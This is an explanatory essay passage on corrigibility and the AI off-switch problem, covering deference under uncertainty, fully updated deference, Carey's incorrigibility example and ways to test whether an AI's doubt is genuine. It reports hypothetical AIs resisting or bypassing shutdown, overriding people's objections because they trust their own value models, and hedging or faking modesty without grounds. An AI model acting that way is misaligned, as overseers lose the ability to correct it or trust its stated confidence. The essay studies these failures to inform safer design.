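Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a robot, Rob, considers booking a hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the hotel's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will accept 60% of the time, and the hotel will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In another version, the range is −10 to 90, and asking is worth only slightly more than booking.

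Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. The last column of the table extends the example by showing how often Rob can mishear before asking becomes worse than booking.

| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, with no mishearing | Highest acceptable rate of mishearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Overconfidence can therefore stop a robot from deferring. Suppose the first range is right, Rob believes the second, and Rob mishears 5% of the time. Asking is actually worth 16.7 and booking is worth 10, but Rob calculates that asking is worth 38.5 and booking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking.

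Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π* is the person's chance of allowing the action, and E[*π*′] is the average rate at which that chance rises with the action's true value. Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is attractive if the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices track what is good for them. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not hand over control, because it knows what to do and the toddler does not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if people reason imperfectly, an AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

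### Limits of deference through uncertainty

An AI with well-calibrated confidence may still not defer to people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* studies an AI and a person who know different things, and finds that the AI's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an AI might have tested a program and found it safe, while the user, who can't see the results, would stop the installation.

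An agent that accurately judges its own fallibility could even have a reason not to ask for information. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that the agent is certain to update correctly. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should allow for errors. Such an agent may be rational to refuse some information, much as someone who knows they overreact to gossip may decide better without hearing it. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also avoid information, because it could mislead them.

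The agent's incentive to defer also depends on what other sources it can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, study those sources, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats what the agent can learn elsewhere as a separate condition for deference, alongside calibration.

Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, developed this into an objection called *fully updated deference*. An AI that is unsure about human values can learn about them by watching people. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from people's objections and has no reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can act on its better knowledge later. Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that had learned human values correctly might not need to defer. But then safety depends on the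 AI learning the right values, and the off switch was supposed to protect people if it learned the wrong ones.

### A wrong model of what people want

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about this dispute, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and would welcome advice, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

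*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of the same problem. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only a person who can advise the AI knows which. But in one AI out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so that it values the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. This AI values the risky action at 2 or more, so no advice can change its choice. In 5% of all games, the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other games earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

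The faulty AI gives each case a 50% chance, and each occurs half the time, so a test of its calibration on that question would find nothing wrong. The error is in a part of the AI that it treats as certain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a related impossibility result for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world but take their reward as given. If catastrophic states carry a positive reward and shutdown carries none, such an agent would continue for another step rather than shut down, even if it had correctly identified its state as catastrophic.

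An off switch that the AI is free to ignore doesn't help in Carey's example. If the AI is forced to obey, the person can average 0.9 by always recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. But a faulty AI will bypass the switch if it can. Carey concludes that obeying a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small component that people have verified, rather than on a correct model of everything people value.

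A learner can also reach a false model of people's values through ordinary evidence. Suppose an assistant considers only two hypotheses about a client, that he wants fast deals or that he wants cheap ones. Under each hypothesis, he follows his preference in 90% of choices. In fact, he mainly wants to avoid lawsuits, and picks the fast deal over the cheap one 60 times out of 100. Each fast choice multiplies the odds in favour of speed by 9, and each cheap choice divides them by 9. If the odds start even, the 20 extra fast choices raise them to more than 10^19 to 1.

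The assistant does have some evidence of a problem, because it expected 90 fast choices and saw only 60. People's choices are observable even if their values are not, so the assistant can build a track record of predicting choices. But it might decide that the client makes mistakes 40% of the time. Each choice would then change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, yet the odds in favour of speed would still be more than 3,000 to 1. Its predictions of the client's choices would now be perfectly calibrated. If the client objected to a fast deal, the assistant would probably treat the objection as another mistake.

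Carey discusses a safeguard from Milli and colleagues in which an AI follows people's suggestions for a fixed number of steps, then checks how accurately its model predicts those suggestions. This could catch an assistant that predicts only 60 out of 100 choices, but it would miss a false model that predicts well during the trial and fails later. However, an AI that never overrides mistaken orders is less useful. *The Veto Variable* cites another result by Milli and colleagues, that an AI with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by obeying their literal instructions. The assistant in the example would mistakenly apply this reasoning to itself.

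### Honest doubt and habitual hedging

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so developers can't solve these problems by making a system as uncertain as possible. A robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action to propose, and the loss in value grows with the number of options. If a system constantly warns that it is unreliable, people may also learn to ignore the warnings.

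When people can check an assistant's answers, they can easily distinguish honest doubt from hedging. Suppose two assistants state 60% confidence in all their legal answers, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. With about 11 checked answers, the expected gap between the second assistant's accuracy and its stated confidence is two standard errors. It takes more checked answers to find out whether an assistant is less confident in the answers it gets wrong. A developer who measured only how often a model declined could mistake general caution, like that of the models in the contract experiment, for self-knowledge.

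When a system's answers can't be marked right or wrong, researchers can't measure its calibration or discrimination, but they can still test whether its doubt responds to evidence. They could remove a fact that matters to one question and see whether the system's confidence falls on that question and not on others. They could also ask the system how much each of its opinions is likely to change after another week of research, let it do the research, and compare its predictions with the actual changes. A system that hedges regardless of the evidence would be unable to predict which opinions would change.

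Passing these tests would show that the doubt reflects what the system knows, but not that its conclusions are true. The assistant that is wrong about its client could pass the second test, because more choices of the same kind would not change its opinion.

Researchers could also judge the reasoning behind a system's doubt. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a system only if it chooses a suitable strategy, such as admitting ignorance, and produces a good answer. They warn that training on outputs alone can teach a system to imitate a wise person's decisions without the reasoning behind them. A system could learn to imitate written reasoning too, since human judges may prefer modest language even when the system has no grounds for modesty. Johnson and colleagues think no benchmark can replace real-world experience with a system, so they think people should introduce such systems slowly.
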